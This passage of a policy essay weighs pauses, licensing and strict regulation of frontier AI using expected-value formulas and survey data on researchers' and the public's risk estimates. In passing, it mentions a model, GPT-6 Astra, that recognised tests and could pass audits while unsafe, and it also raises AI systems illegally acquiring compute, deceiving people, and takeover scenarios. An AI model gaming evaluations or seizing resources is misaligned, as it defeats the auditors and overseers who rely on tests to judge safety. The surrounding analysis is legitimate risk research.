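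There is reason to expect binding rules to remove some risk. Shulman and Thornley note that the developers most likely to deploy a dangerous system are the ones who most underestimate the danger. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system to be safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases such a system. An outside auditor who misses the problem 20% of the time would cut that to under 10%. But this assumes that the auditor's errors are independent of the developers', which is optimistic. Auditors would use many of the same tests as the companies, and a model that recognises tests, as GPT-6 Astra often did, could pass both despite being unsafe.

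### Irreversibility and the worst case

Advocates of precaution stress that extinction is permanent. A government can later relax rules that are too strict, but it may not be able to correct the mistake of permitting too much. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its potential harm is irreversible.

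The formula can give a rough value for keeping the choice open. Suppose the default risk is either 2% or 20%, with even odds, and a year of study would reveal which. Committing now to Anna's three-year pause raises the score by 3.2 hundredths on average. Pausing for one year, and continuing only if the risk turns out to be 20%, raises it by 3.6, even if that year does nothing to reduce a 2% risk. Flexibility adds some value here, but most of the gain comes from being able to pause at all. A licensing office offers some of the same flexibility with smaller losses, because officials can tighten its conditions if new evidence points to greater risk.

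Delay also has permanent effects, since people die while waiting for a cure, and a bad law can remain in force after the fear that produced it has passed. These losses are smaller than extinction, so irreversibility still favours caution, though not unlimited caution.

Some people go further and recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, maximin can't rank the policies, because extinction could happen under any of them, including a ban that somebody evades. One can instead compare policies at the highest default risk that seems credible, and at 20% the pause does best in the table. But the answer then depends entirely on which extreme cases people consider, and a critic could add one in which enforcing a pause starts a nuclear war.

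The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, examined the maximin rule in a 2020 article called *Maximin*. He thinks the rule is generally a terrible idea for regulatory policy because it tends to make people worse off. He allows that it may make sense when officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes and the worst outcome is catastrophic, but even then he worries about precautions that are very expensive or give up very large gains. By that standard, licensing is easier to defend than a long pause.

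### Side effects of rules

Licensing could protect the companies that already dominate AI. A safety case that costs $50 million would be a nuisance to Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties, as California's 2025 law does for companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less. Fewer competitors might also mean less pressure to cut corners, as in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. People who worry mainly about AI going out of control may therefore mind reduced competition less than people who worry about a few companies becoming too powerful.

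Rules could also push development to other countries. If a rule cuts the risk at home from 3% to 2.1%, and the risk is 5% wherever the work goes, total risk falls as long as less than about 31% of frontier development moves. If the risk abroad is 10%, total risk falls only if less than about 11% moves. Chevalier fears that if the United States constrains its own AI, poorer countries that badly want the economic benefits might speed up in response. She thinks countries might also free-ride on American spending on alignment research, but that would do much less damage, since the research would still lower the risk.

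Other dangers compete for the same effort. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Cost-benefit analysis supports every measure whose benefits exceed its costs, so AI rules needn't displace pandemic monitoring unless the budget is fixed. The two may still compete for skilled officials, who are probably scarcer than money.

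AI might also help prevent pandemics, which would make delaying it dangerous. Ord puts the existential risk from pandemics at 3% per century, or about 0.03 percentage points a year. Even if AI would have eliminated that risk, a three-month delay would add less than 0.01 points. A rule that removed 30% of a 3% risk of AI catastrophe would reduce total risk by 0.9 points, so this is a weak objection to strict regulation.

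### Whether a few percent is a tiny probability

In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that the trade looks worthwhile even if there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance he is honest. Critics say that arguments about extinction work the same way, because a large enough loss can justify any sacrifice, however unlikely the disaster.

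A 3% risk is not tiny, but the stranger could also point out that the disaster he offers to prevent is quite likely. The argument depends on the chance that paying him makes a difference. For the rule in the table, with a default risk of 3%, that chance is 0.9%, or about one in 110. For a rule that removes only a fiftieth of the risk, it is about one in 1,700. Governments routinely act on smaller chances. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so the average person's annual risk is about one in 8,000, yet hardly anyone rejects seat-belt laws because that risk is too small.

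The stranger's trick also depends on stakes with no upper limit. If the loss of countless future people counts in full, reducing the risk by one in a billion could justify ruining everyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley accept that this reasoning would demand extreme sacrifices, and argue that no democracy would keep a policy that required them. They want governments to spend only what cost-benefit analysis supports, which is roughly what citizens would pay for their own safety. At $10 million per life, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth one cent to each person.

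### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use the probabilities of catastrophe on which this arithmetic depends. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as car insurers do. Nothing similar to AI extinction has happened, and the usual substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Another way is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency changes with size, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government.

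The last is to trust the forecaster's judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median specialist forecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust their estimate of AI risk, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never reports anything below 1%. Being reasonably sure of telling which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. They also suspect that estimates lean high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks, and because some scoring methods give an unlimited penalty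 to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

Their formula implies that gross exaggeration would be easier to detect. For a forecaster who never goes below 10%, about ten thousand forecasts would be enough under the first method. That is still a lot, and because the forecasts would have to be about other subjects, they wouldn't prove that anyone is good at predicting extinction.

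Narayanan and Kapoor say that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must defend their numbers. But developers also impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, and an estimate of 0.01% has no better foundation than one of 5%. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see what justifies Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that restricting AI development would probably raise it.

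A legislator needs only the risks of catastrophe with and without a law, and estimating them doesn't require imagining a world where nobody tries to make AI safe. Another commenter went too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach is useless because p(doom) has no clear baseline. He argued that one can ask how dangerous asteroids would be if people did nothing about them, but that companies always do something about safety, since customers want AI that behaves as intended.

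#### Two numbers instead of one

A brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends tools that separate ignorance from chance. In its example, someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. She knows of only one side with a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of only 1/6, which the brief calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, since only two are certainly blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers measures her ignorance and would close if she saw the other sides. If asked for a single probability, she might say one in three, based on the sides she has seen.

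For AI, the evidence for catastrophe might support a Belief of 2%, while the evidence against it supports a Belief of 70% that it won't happen, which leaves a Plausibility of 30%. These figures are invented, but they show officials that better evidence might resolve most of the uncertainty, which a single figure of 10% would hide. CSET thinks policymakers need to ask only two further questions, about the strength of the evidence for the risk and the strength of the evidence against it. The method still requires judgement, since experts have to decide how far each piece of evidence supports each conclusion, and it gives no rule for choosing a policy when the two numbers point to different ones.

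#### Why more evidence might not settle it

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes the deeper objection that the probability of AI catastrophe is not canonical. A probability is canonical if reasonable people with different theories would converge on it as evidence accumulates. The chance of an asteroid strike is canonical because each new observation of an orbit narrows the estimate. The essay argues that evidence about AI catastrophe doesn't accumulate this way, because a theory that predicts disaster and a theory that predicts safety both predict ordinary years beforehand, so those years don't bring the estimates closer together.

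Suppose catastrophe has a 50% chance in a "dangerous world" and a 1% chance in a "safe world". Hana is 90% sure that we live in the dangerous one and Ivan is 10% sure, so she puts the risk at 45% and he puts it at 6%. If another quiet year is equally likely in both worlds, it gives neither of them a reason to change their estimate. Some events could even widen their disagreement. When a model finds many security holes, Hana may conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while Ivan may see a warning that will prompt governments to act.

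The essay also argues that no finite simulation of the future could show that a loss of human potential is "permanent", because people might still recover after the simulation ends. This is a problem for the definition of catastrophe used here, but it matters little for policy. A legislator could instead define catastrophe as a loss of control that lasts 50 years, and would want nearly the same rules.

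The essay's remedy is for people who disagree to agree in advance on what a particular observation would show. Suppose Hana and Ivan agree that a certain kind of incident, such as an AI system illegally acquiring large amounts of computing power, is five times as likely in the dangerous world. After three independent incidents of this kind, she would put the risk at 50% and he would put it at 47%. So the objection holds only as long as the theories make the same predictions about what comes before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and the optimists probably disagree about how often AI systems will deceive people in the next two years, so evidence from that period could change at least one side's estimate.

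### Choosing with only a range

If strict regulation removes 30% of the risk and causes three months of delay, it scores better in the table than carrying on as now at every default risk from 1% to 20%. A minister whose advisers agree only on that range would not need a better forecast to reject carrying on as now.

The range doesn't settle whether she should go further and pause. If she thinks every value in it is equally likely, her average is 10.5%, and the pause is slightly better than the rule, gaining 2.9 hundredths over carrying on compared with 2.7. If she thinks the risk is as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 10% and 20%, her average falls to 6.3%, and the rule is better, gaining 1.5 compared with 0.6. She might instead want to limit how far her choice could fall short of the best policy. The largest shortfall is 2.9 hundredths for the rule (if the risk is 20%), 2.5 for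 the pause (if the risk is 1%) and 8.3 for carrying on. By that standard the pause is slightly better, but the margins are far too small to trust given how rough the inputs are.

The minister could reasonably start with the rule and decide now what evidence would persuade her to switch to a pause. Hana and Ivan's method would help, since she needs to know only whether the risk is above or below about 10%. She should also pay for anything that would make a later pause easier to verify.

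The effect of the rule is as uncertain as the risk itself. If the rule might raise the risk by a tenth, for example by driving developers abroad, it is no longer safe across the range, because it could lower the score by 0.021 at a default risk of 20%. The most robust measures cause almost no delay and are unlikely to backfire. Examples are reporting incidents, protecting models from theft, and giving outsiders access to test them. These measures also help against ordinary crime and accidents, so they are the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt, one that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible.

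The commenter who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also asked whether such policies would be enough if the risk were high. They probably wouldn't be, because at a default risk of 20%, a reporting duty that removed 3% of the risk without any delay would gain 0.6 hundredths, compared with 5.4 for the stricter rule.

### Laws that contain no forecast

Legislators have so far regulated frontier AI without estimating the probability of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but it doesn't estimate either for AI as a whole. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that regulators can check without making a forecast.

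California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers risks that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", terms the law doesn't define as percentages. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't have to prove beforehand that their next model is safe, so the law is much weaker than strict regulation. Its supporters never had to show that the default risk was 1% or 10%, because the duties are light enough to be worthwhile in either case. Supporters of a licensing regime that delayed every frontier model for months would find it harder to avoid giving such an estimate.

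## What surveys show about stated probabilities and preferred policies

If voters and researchers decide whether to support a pause by asking how likely a catastrophe is, those who give higher odds should favour a pause more often. Testing this requires both answers from the same respondents, and such data are scarce. The little there is suggests that people who take the risk more seriously want AI developed later, but it doesn't show how much an extra ten percentage points of risk changes their preferences.

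### Totals that can't reveal a link

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, it ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest dates from December 2024, but the group did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, says that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

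AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. It also asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 29% the current one, and 34% a slower one.

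These published totals are compatible with almost any relationship between the two answers, even implausible ones. Across three versions of the risk question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. Suppose the same people answered the question about pace. If everyone who wanted a slower pace was among that 51%, then two-thirds of the more worried researchers want to slow down and none of the others do. If they were all among the remaining 49%, then 69% of the less worried researchers want to slow down and none of the more worried ones do.

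Comparing two rounds of the survey doesn't solve the problem. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports the researchers' preferences about the pace of AI development.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
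| Median probability of catastrophe | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Prefer a slower pace | about 35% | 34% |
| Prefer the current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer a faster pace | about 35% | 34% |
| Prefer a much slower pace | about 5% | 9% |

These changes don't show whether the odds affect the pace researchers prefer. The median estimate doubled while the share who wanted a slower pace stayed about the same, but different people answered each time, and the median exaggerates the change. Researchers tend to choose round numbers, so the median moves from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them give at least 10%. In 2023 the share who did was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). A few higher answers could have doubled the median, and the mean rose by only about two points. The share who wanted a much slower pace nearly doubled,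 but the totals don't show whether those were the people whose estimates had risen.

The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These were not necessarily the same people, and nearly half of the respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The reported share therefore depends partly on whether it includes people who want a halt as well as those who want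 a slower pace.

Journalists sometimes combine one group's policy preferences with another group's risk estimates. Semafor mentions the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, then illustrates the danger with estimates from 272 experts whom MIT researchers had surveyed. Such a combination can't show whether either group's fears led to its preferences.

### Answers from the same people

The closest thing to a direct test is a small survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Field asked them when people should build AGI, defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The options were never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Respondents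 also rated their agreement with nine statements, including that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.

Respondents who took the risk more seriously wanted AGI later, and Field describes this as one of the strongest correlations in the data. People who wanted AGI soon also agreed more with the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Their average rating was 3.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 1.8 among people who never wanted AGI.

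This is evidence that the two attitudes go together, but it doesn't show how strongly a probability affects support for a pause. Field measured concern with agreement scales instead of percentages, so we can't calculate how preferences change between a 5% risk and a 20% risk. Someone who wants AGI "eventually, but not soon" could also favor a treaty, licensing or less investment. The answers about the off switch suggest that people's preferences may depend on whether they think they could recover from a mistake, as Clara's did, as well as on how likely they think a mistake is.

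An experiment that changed people's estimates of the risk and then asked about policy would be better evidence than a correlation. Field gave each respondent one of four readings at random, including a passage from Aschenbrenner's case for racing and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The readings changed opinions only slightly, so the experiment couldn't show whether changing someone's estimate of the risk changes the policy they prefer.

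*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and their mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

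Both measures rose together, but Soares was arguing that the risk was high and urgent, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Agreeing that the risk should be a global priority also doesn't mean supporting a pause. The answers do show that people can consider the risk a priority without thinking it very likely. Before the event, 43% of the audience put the risk below 40% and only 7% didn't agree that it should be a priority, so at least five in six of those who gave the lower estimates agreed.

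Interviews also show that people who share a concern can disagree about the remedy. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, of whom 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers suggested different remedies, and some explained why a particular remedy might be worse than the problem. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about half, thinks companies could stop unilaterally, while Neel Nanda, who puts it at 10% or more, stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work reduces the risk. Palisade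 found its interviewees largely through its own contacts, so these cases don't show how common such combinations of views are.

### Experts who estimated risks but not policies

The MIT survey comes closer than most to measuring conditional risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, first if organisations and governments added no new precautions and then if they adopted "pragmatic mitigations".

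Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With the mitigations, five risks remained above 10%. One of the five was AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which Scribner charts at 21.5% without new precautions. The experts therefore expected mitigations to reduce that risk by at most a little over half.

These answers are more useful to a government than a single forecast. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a pause is usually meant to prevent much worse outcomes. "Pragmatic mitigations" could also cover many different policies. An expert who thinks they would halve the risk might oppose a pause because that seems good enough, or support one because half the risk would remain.

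The Forecasting Research Institute runs forecasting panels on AI and collects estimates that it can later score. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, it asked its panel in late spring 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. Policy preferences can't be scored this way, because wanting a pause is neither accurate nor inaccurate. The institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which worried participants and sceptics tried to find out which future events would change their forecasts. Such work can explain why people give different odds, but it doesn't show which policies they would choose if they agreed on the odds.

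Expert medians also differ greatly between groups. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of AI causing extinction this century was roughly 3%, the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. That was about eight times the specialist forecasters' 0.38%. AI Impacts' median was 10%, but it covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction, which probably explains only part of the difference.

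### What the public wants

YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought AI would probably become impossible for humans to control.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely, published a poll the same month. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans in it thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this result. But the poll they cite, from May 2023, found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed a risk to humanity, which is a belief about danger and not a policy preference. Although the two figures are similar, they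 don't show that the people who fear AI are the same people who want a ban, or that they want it because of that fear.

If both 2025 results had come from one sample, support for the prohibition could be anywhere from 32% to 100% among people who expected AI to destroy humanity, and from 23% to 100% among everyone else. At least 11% of the public would have to support the prohibition without thinking that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

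Polls from 2023 point the same way. Roussel and colleagues report that about 60% of respondents supported the proposed six-month pause, while 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. These figures came from separate polls, but if both were right for the whole public, at least 17% of people supported the pause without being even somewhat concerned about extinction. They may have been thinking about jobs, false information, or the speed of change. 80,000 Hours says, without naming a poll, that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but people can believe this for reasons unrelated to extinction.

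None of these questions covered what people would give up. A respondent who wants superintelligence to be demonstrably safe might answer differently after hearing that a pause would delay medical research, or that China would not join it. Ben would probably agree with the 64% that nobody should build unsafe superintelligence, but still vote against a pause that only his own country observed.

### Why a correlation could mislead

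A larger survey might find that people who give higher odds of catastrophe are much more likely to support a pause. This could happen in several ways even if the odds had little influence on their choice.

Some people may choose a number to fit a policy they already support. Someone who distrusts AI companies and therefore wants a pause might say 30% because it sounds high enough to justify one. This is easier because most people do not hold their estimates firmly. Before the Harvard event, only 17% of respondents were very or completely confident in the probability they had given.

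Group membership can also produce a link between stated probabilities and preferred policies. Suppose a survey covers 100 safety researchers and 900 other researchers, and that 80% of the safety researchers and 30% of the others give high odds of catastrophe. Suppose also that 90% of the safety researchers and 25% of the others favour a pause, and that within each group the odds people give make no difference to whether they favour one. In the whole sample, 40% of the people who give high odds would still favour a pause, compared with 27% of those who give low odds.

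This probably accounts for some of Field's result. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, but they strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. If safety researchers differed from everyone else by as much on the timing of AGI, and answers to the two questions were otherwise unrelated, the correlation between those answers would be about 0.18. Field's chart of the strongest correlations includes only those of at least 0.25, so safety researchers are unlikely to explain the whole link.

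General worry about AI could have the same effect. Portfolio reports that 83% of the researchers in the 2024 survey were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A researcher worried about both might give a high probability of extinction and want a slower pace mainly because of deepfakes. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

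The wording of a question can change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the median was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Risk estimates also depend heavily on what respondents assume about policy. AI Impacts doesn't tell them what to assume, so a treaty supporter who expects governments to sign, as Dora does, may give fairly low odds of catastrophe. Such answers would weaken the link between high odds and support for a pause. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which comes closer to asking for the default risk.

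The answer format matters too. AI Impacts let researchers enter any number, but the Harvard audience chose among seven ranges, with 40% to 60% in the middle. Someone with no idea of the answer might well pick the middle range, whose midpoint is ten times the 2023 researchers' median.

Nine out of ten researchers invited by AI Impacts didn't reply, and the group thinks that people at frontier companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. If people with strong opinions are the most likely to answer, a survey will contain many worried researchers who want a pause and many unworried ones who want to race, but too few in between. The link between stated probabilities and preferred policies would then look stronger than it is among researchers in general.

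### A survey that would settle it

A better survey would collect two probabilities from each respondent, the risk of catastrophe by default and the risk under a specific pause. The pause would need to be defined by who stops, for how long, and how compliance is checked. Respondents would then say whether they supported that pause, how much they thought would be lost in a year of delay, and how bad it would be if a rival got ahead.

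These questions could separate people who care about the size of the risk from people who care about how much a pause would reduce it. Under the formula used to score Anna's options, a three-year pause like hers must remove about 3.2 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 40% but thinks the pause would remove only 2 points should therefore oppose it, while someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks the pause would remove 4 points should support it. If most such respondents gave the opposite answers, that would suggest they were reacting to the overall probability of catastrophe, or that their choice had little to do with either number.

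The researchers could ask half the respondents about policy first, to see whether people adjust their probabilities to match their policy answers. They should also record where respondents work, and question the same people again a year later. If someone's estimate has doubled and her employer hasn't changed, comparing her old and new views of the pause would be much better evidence of how estimates affect policy preferences than comparing her with a stranger.

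AI Impacts may be able to answer a simpler version of the question without a new survey. If the same researchers answered its questions about risk and pace, it could compare the pace preferred by those who put the risk at 10% or more with the pace preferred by the rest. With about 1,500 people, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 5 percentage points. With a sample the size of Field's, it would be about 18 points, so a survey that small could easily miss a fairly large effect.

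## Which policies follow from which beliefs and values

A full set of answers to that imagined survey would supply the inputs for the value formula used to score Anna's options, (1 − R)(1 − L·v) − D·d. Changing one answer at a time shows which answers decide the policy.

### Break-even points

Take a coordinated pause of three years that removes 60% of the default risk p. Suppose that a rival has a 20% chance of ending up ahead whether or not everyone pauses, and that this would destroy 30% of the value of the future. The pause then beats racing if

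$$0.6p \times 0.94 > 3D$$

If a year of delay loses 0.01, the pause is worthwhile when the default risk p is above about 5.3%. For Greta, who counts future generations and puts the loss at only 0.001 a year, the threshold is about 0.5%. For Farid, who counts only people now alive and puts the loss at 0.025 a year, it is about 13%. So Greta should support this pause at a default risk of 2%, and Farid should oppose it at 12%.

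The next table again uses a loss of 0.01 a year. It shows how far each input can change, with the others held fixed, before racing becomes the better choice.

| Input | Starting value | Racing wins at p = 10% if the input is | Racing wins at p = 20% if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that the pause removes | 60% | below 32% | below 16% |
| Loss per year of delay (D) | 0.01 | above 0.019 | above 0.038 |
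| Length of the pause | 3 years | above 5.6 years | above 11.3 years |
| Rival's chance of ending up ahead if there is a pause | 20% | above 29% | above 50% |

The harm from a rival's victory (L) is left out because, if the rival also stops, no value of L changes the choice at these risks. L matters a great deal if the rival carries on. If pausing raised the rival's chance of ending up ahead to 50%, racing would be the better choice once L exceeded 10% with a default risk of 10%, or 30% with a default risk of 20%.

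A pause that removes less than about 3% of the risk is worse than racing at any p, even 100%. If the pause raises the risk, a higher p widens the gap. Evidence that AI is more dangerous gives someone with either belief no reason to support a pause, unless it also changes their mind about what pausing does.

How long to pause depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra year shrinks. In Gan's model of two countries, if the danger ends once one country finishes, the remaining risk is 7% after a two-year joint pause, 2.3% after three years and 1.5% after four. By the formula, the third year is worthwhile for anyone who loses less than 0.044 a year from delay, and the fourth only for someone who loses less than about 0.0075. Farid would stop after three years and Greta would continue for at least a fourth, a small disagreement compared with the one about whether to pause at all.

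A pause also prolongs any dangers that AI would have ended. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to other risks, including future synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. If other causes carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and successful AI would end that risk at once, Greta's threshold doubles from 0.5% to 1%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the threshold rises to about 5.4%. These thresholds roughly match *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which puts the risk that humanity as a whole could rationally accept at a few percent.

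D depends partly on how the pause is designed. According to 80,000 Hours, growth would still roughly double from one year to the next during the slowdown in *AI 2040*, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs, so people would already have many of AI's benefits. If such a slowdown loses 0.003 a year instead of 0.01, a three-year pause is worthwhile when the default risk is above 1.6%, instead of 5.3%.

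The delay term would grow without limit for a permanent halt, so a better comparison uses N, the value of the present world as a share of a full success. Never building superintelligence beats racing if N is greater than 0.94(1 − p). At N = 0.9 this requires a default risk p above about 4%, and at N = 0.5 above 47%. Bostrom's simplest figures for people now alive put N at about 0.03, which gives his 97% threshold again. Two people who agree that the risk is 30% can therefore disagree about a permanent ban solely because they value the present world differently relative to a full success.

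### Seven profiles

The table applies the formula to seven sets of beliefs. People who count only those alive now lose 0.025 a year from delay, and people who also count future generations lose 0.001. Strict regulation is also an option in every row, and it removes 30% of the risk while delaying AI by three months. Pauses last three years unless the table gives another length.

| Default risk | What a pause would do | Rivals | Would people learn from small failures in time? | Whose interests count | Best policy |
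|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A 50-year halt cuts the risk to 30%, a three-year pause to 85% | Would join | No | Future generations too | Halt for decades |
| 40% | Cuts the risk to 38% but raises the rival's chance of ending up ahead from 20% to 70% | Would race on, and their victory would destroy half the value | No | Either | Racing |
| 20% | Cuts the risk to 8% | Would join | No | Future generations too | Coordinated pause |
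| 20% | Cuts the risk to 17% | Would join | Yes, which halves the risk for half a year's delay | People now alive | Iterative deployment |
| 3% | Cuts the risk to 1.2% | Would join | No | People now alive | Strict regulation |
| 3% | Cuts the risk to 1.2% | Would join | No | Future generations too | Coordinated pause |
| 0.2% | Cuts the risk to 0.08% | Would join | No | People now alive | Carrying on, with duties that cause no delay |

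The person who puts the risk at 40% and still wants to race scores racing at 0.54 and a lone pause at 0.40 or less. But this position needs more support than Ben's did, because racing also has to score higher than strict regulation. Domestic rules that cut the risk to 28% without helping the rival would score at least 0.64. Racing without those rules scores higher only if they raise the rival's chance of ending up ahead from 20% to about 50%. It is hard to believe that a three-month delay would do that unless the race is nearly level. Most people who think the risk is that high and fear a rival should therefore favor racing under strict domestic rules.

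The two people at 3% agree on every fact and differ only in whose interests they count. For the one who counts only people now alive, the rule's advantage is tiny, and a fourth month of delay would cancel nearly all of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a stronger case for acting on low odds. Its model implies that if nobody can halt AI, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at odds like LeCun's. But that amount is for avoiding catastrophe with certainty, which no licensing office can guarantee, so it is an upper limit on what a real rule is worth.

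The columns aren't independent. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that if progress is gradual, people will see the danger in existing systems, and an agreement between the United States and China will become more likely. If progress speeds up sharply, the first company whose AI starts improving itself could gain a lead of many effective years, which increases the pressure to race. Someone who trusts warnings therefore has some reason to expect a treaty to become possible, and could support step-by-step deployment now and a coordinated pause later.

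The policy a person favors doesn't settle what they should work on. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a takeover risk of 7% under his Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. Yet he advises concentrating on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. This is consistent if political will for Plan A is scarce and one person can do little to create it. A safety researcher at Anthropic may therefore want a treaty more than some people who protest against the company do.

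### Combinations that are hard to defend together

Some people say that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that their own company substantially reduces the risk. Suppose the company has a 30% chance of leading, and would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 90% if it led, compared with 92% for its rivals. Its existence then lowers the total risk by only 0.6 points. The company would make a much larger difference if it were far safer than its rivals. If its own probability of causing a catastrophe were 30%, the total would fall from 92% to about 73%. But then its founders shouldn't say that doom is nearly certain whoever builds AI, and they should give outsiders some evidence that their company is safer. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends careful AI projects, among other things, but acknowledges that much of its audience assumes they do more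 harm than good.

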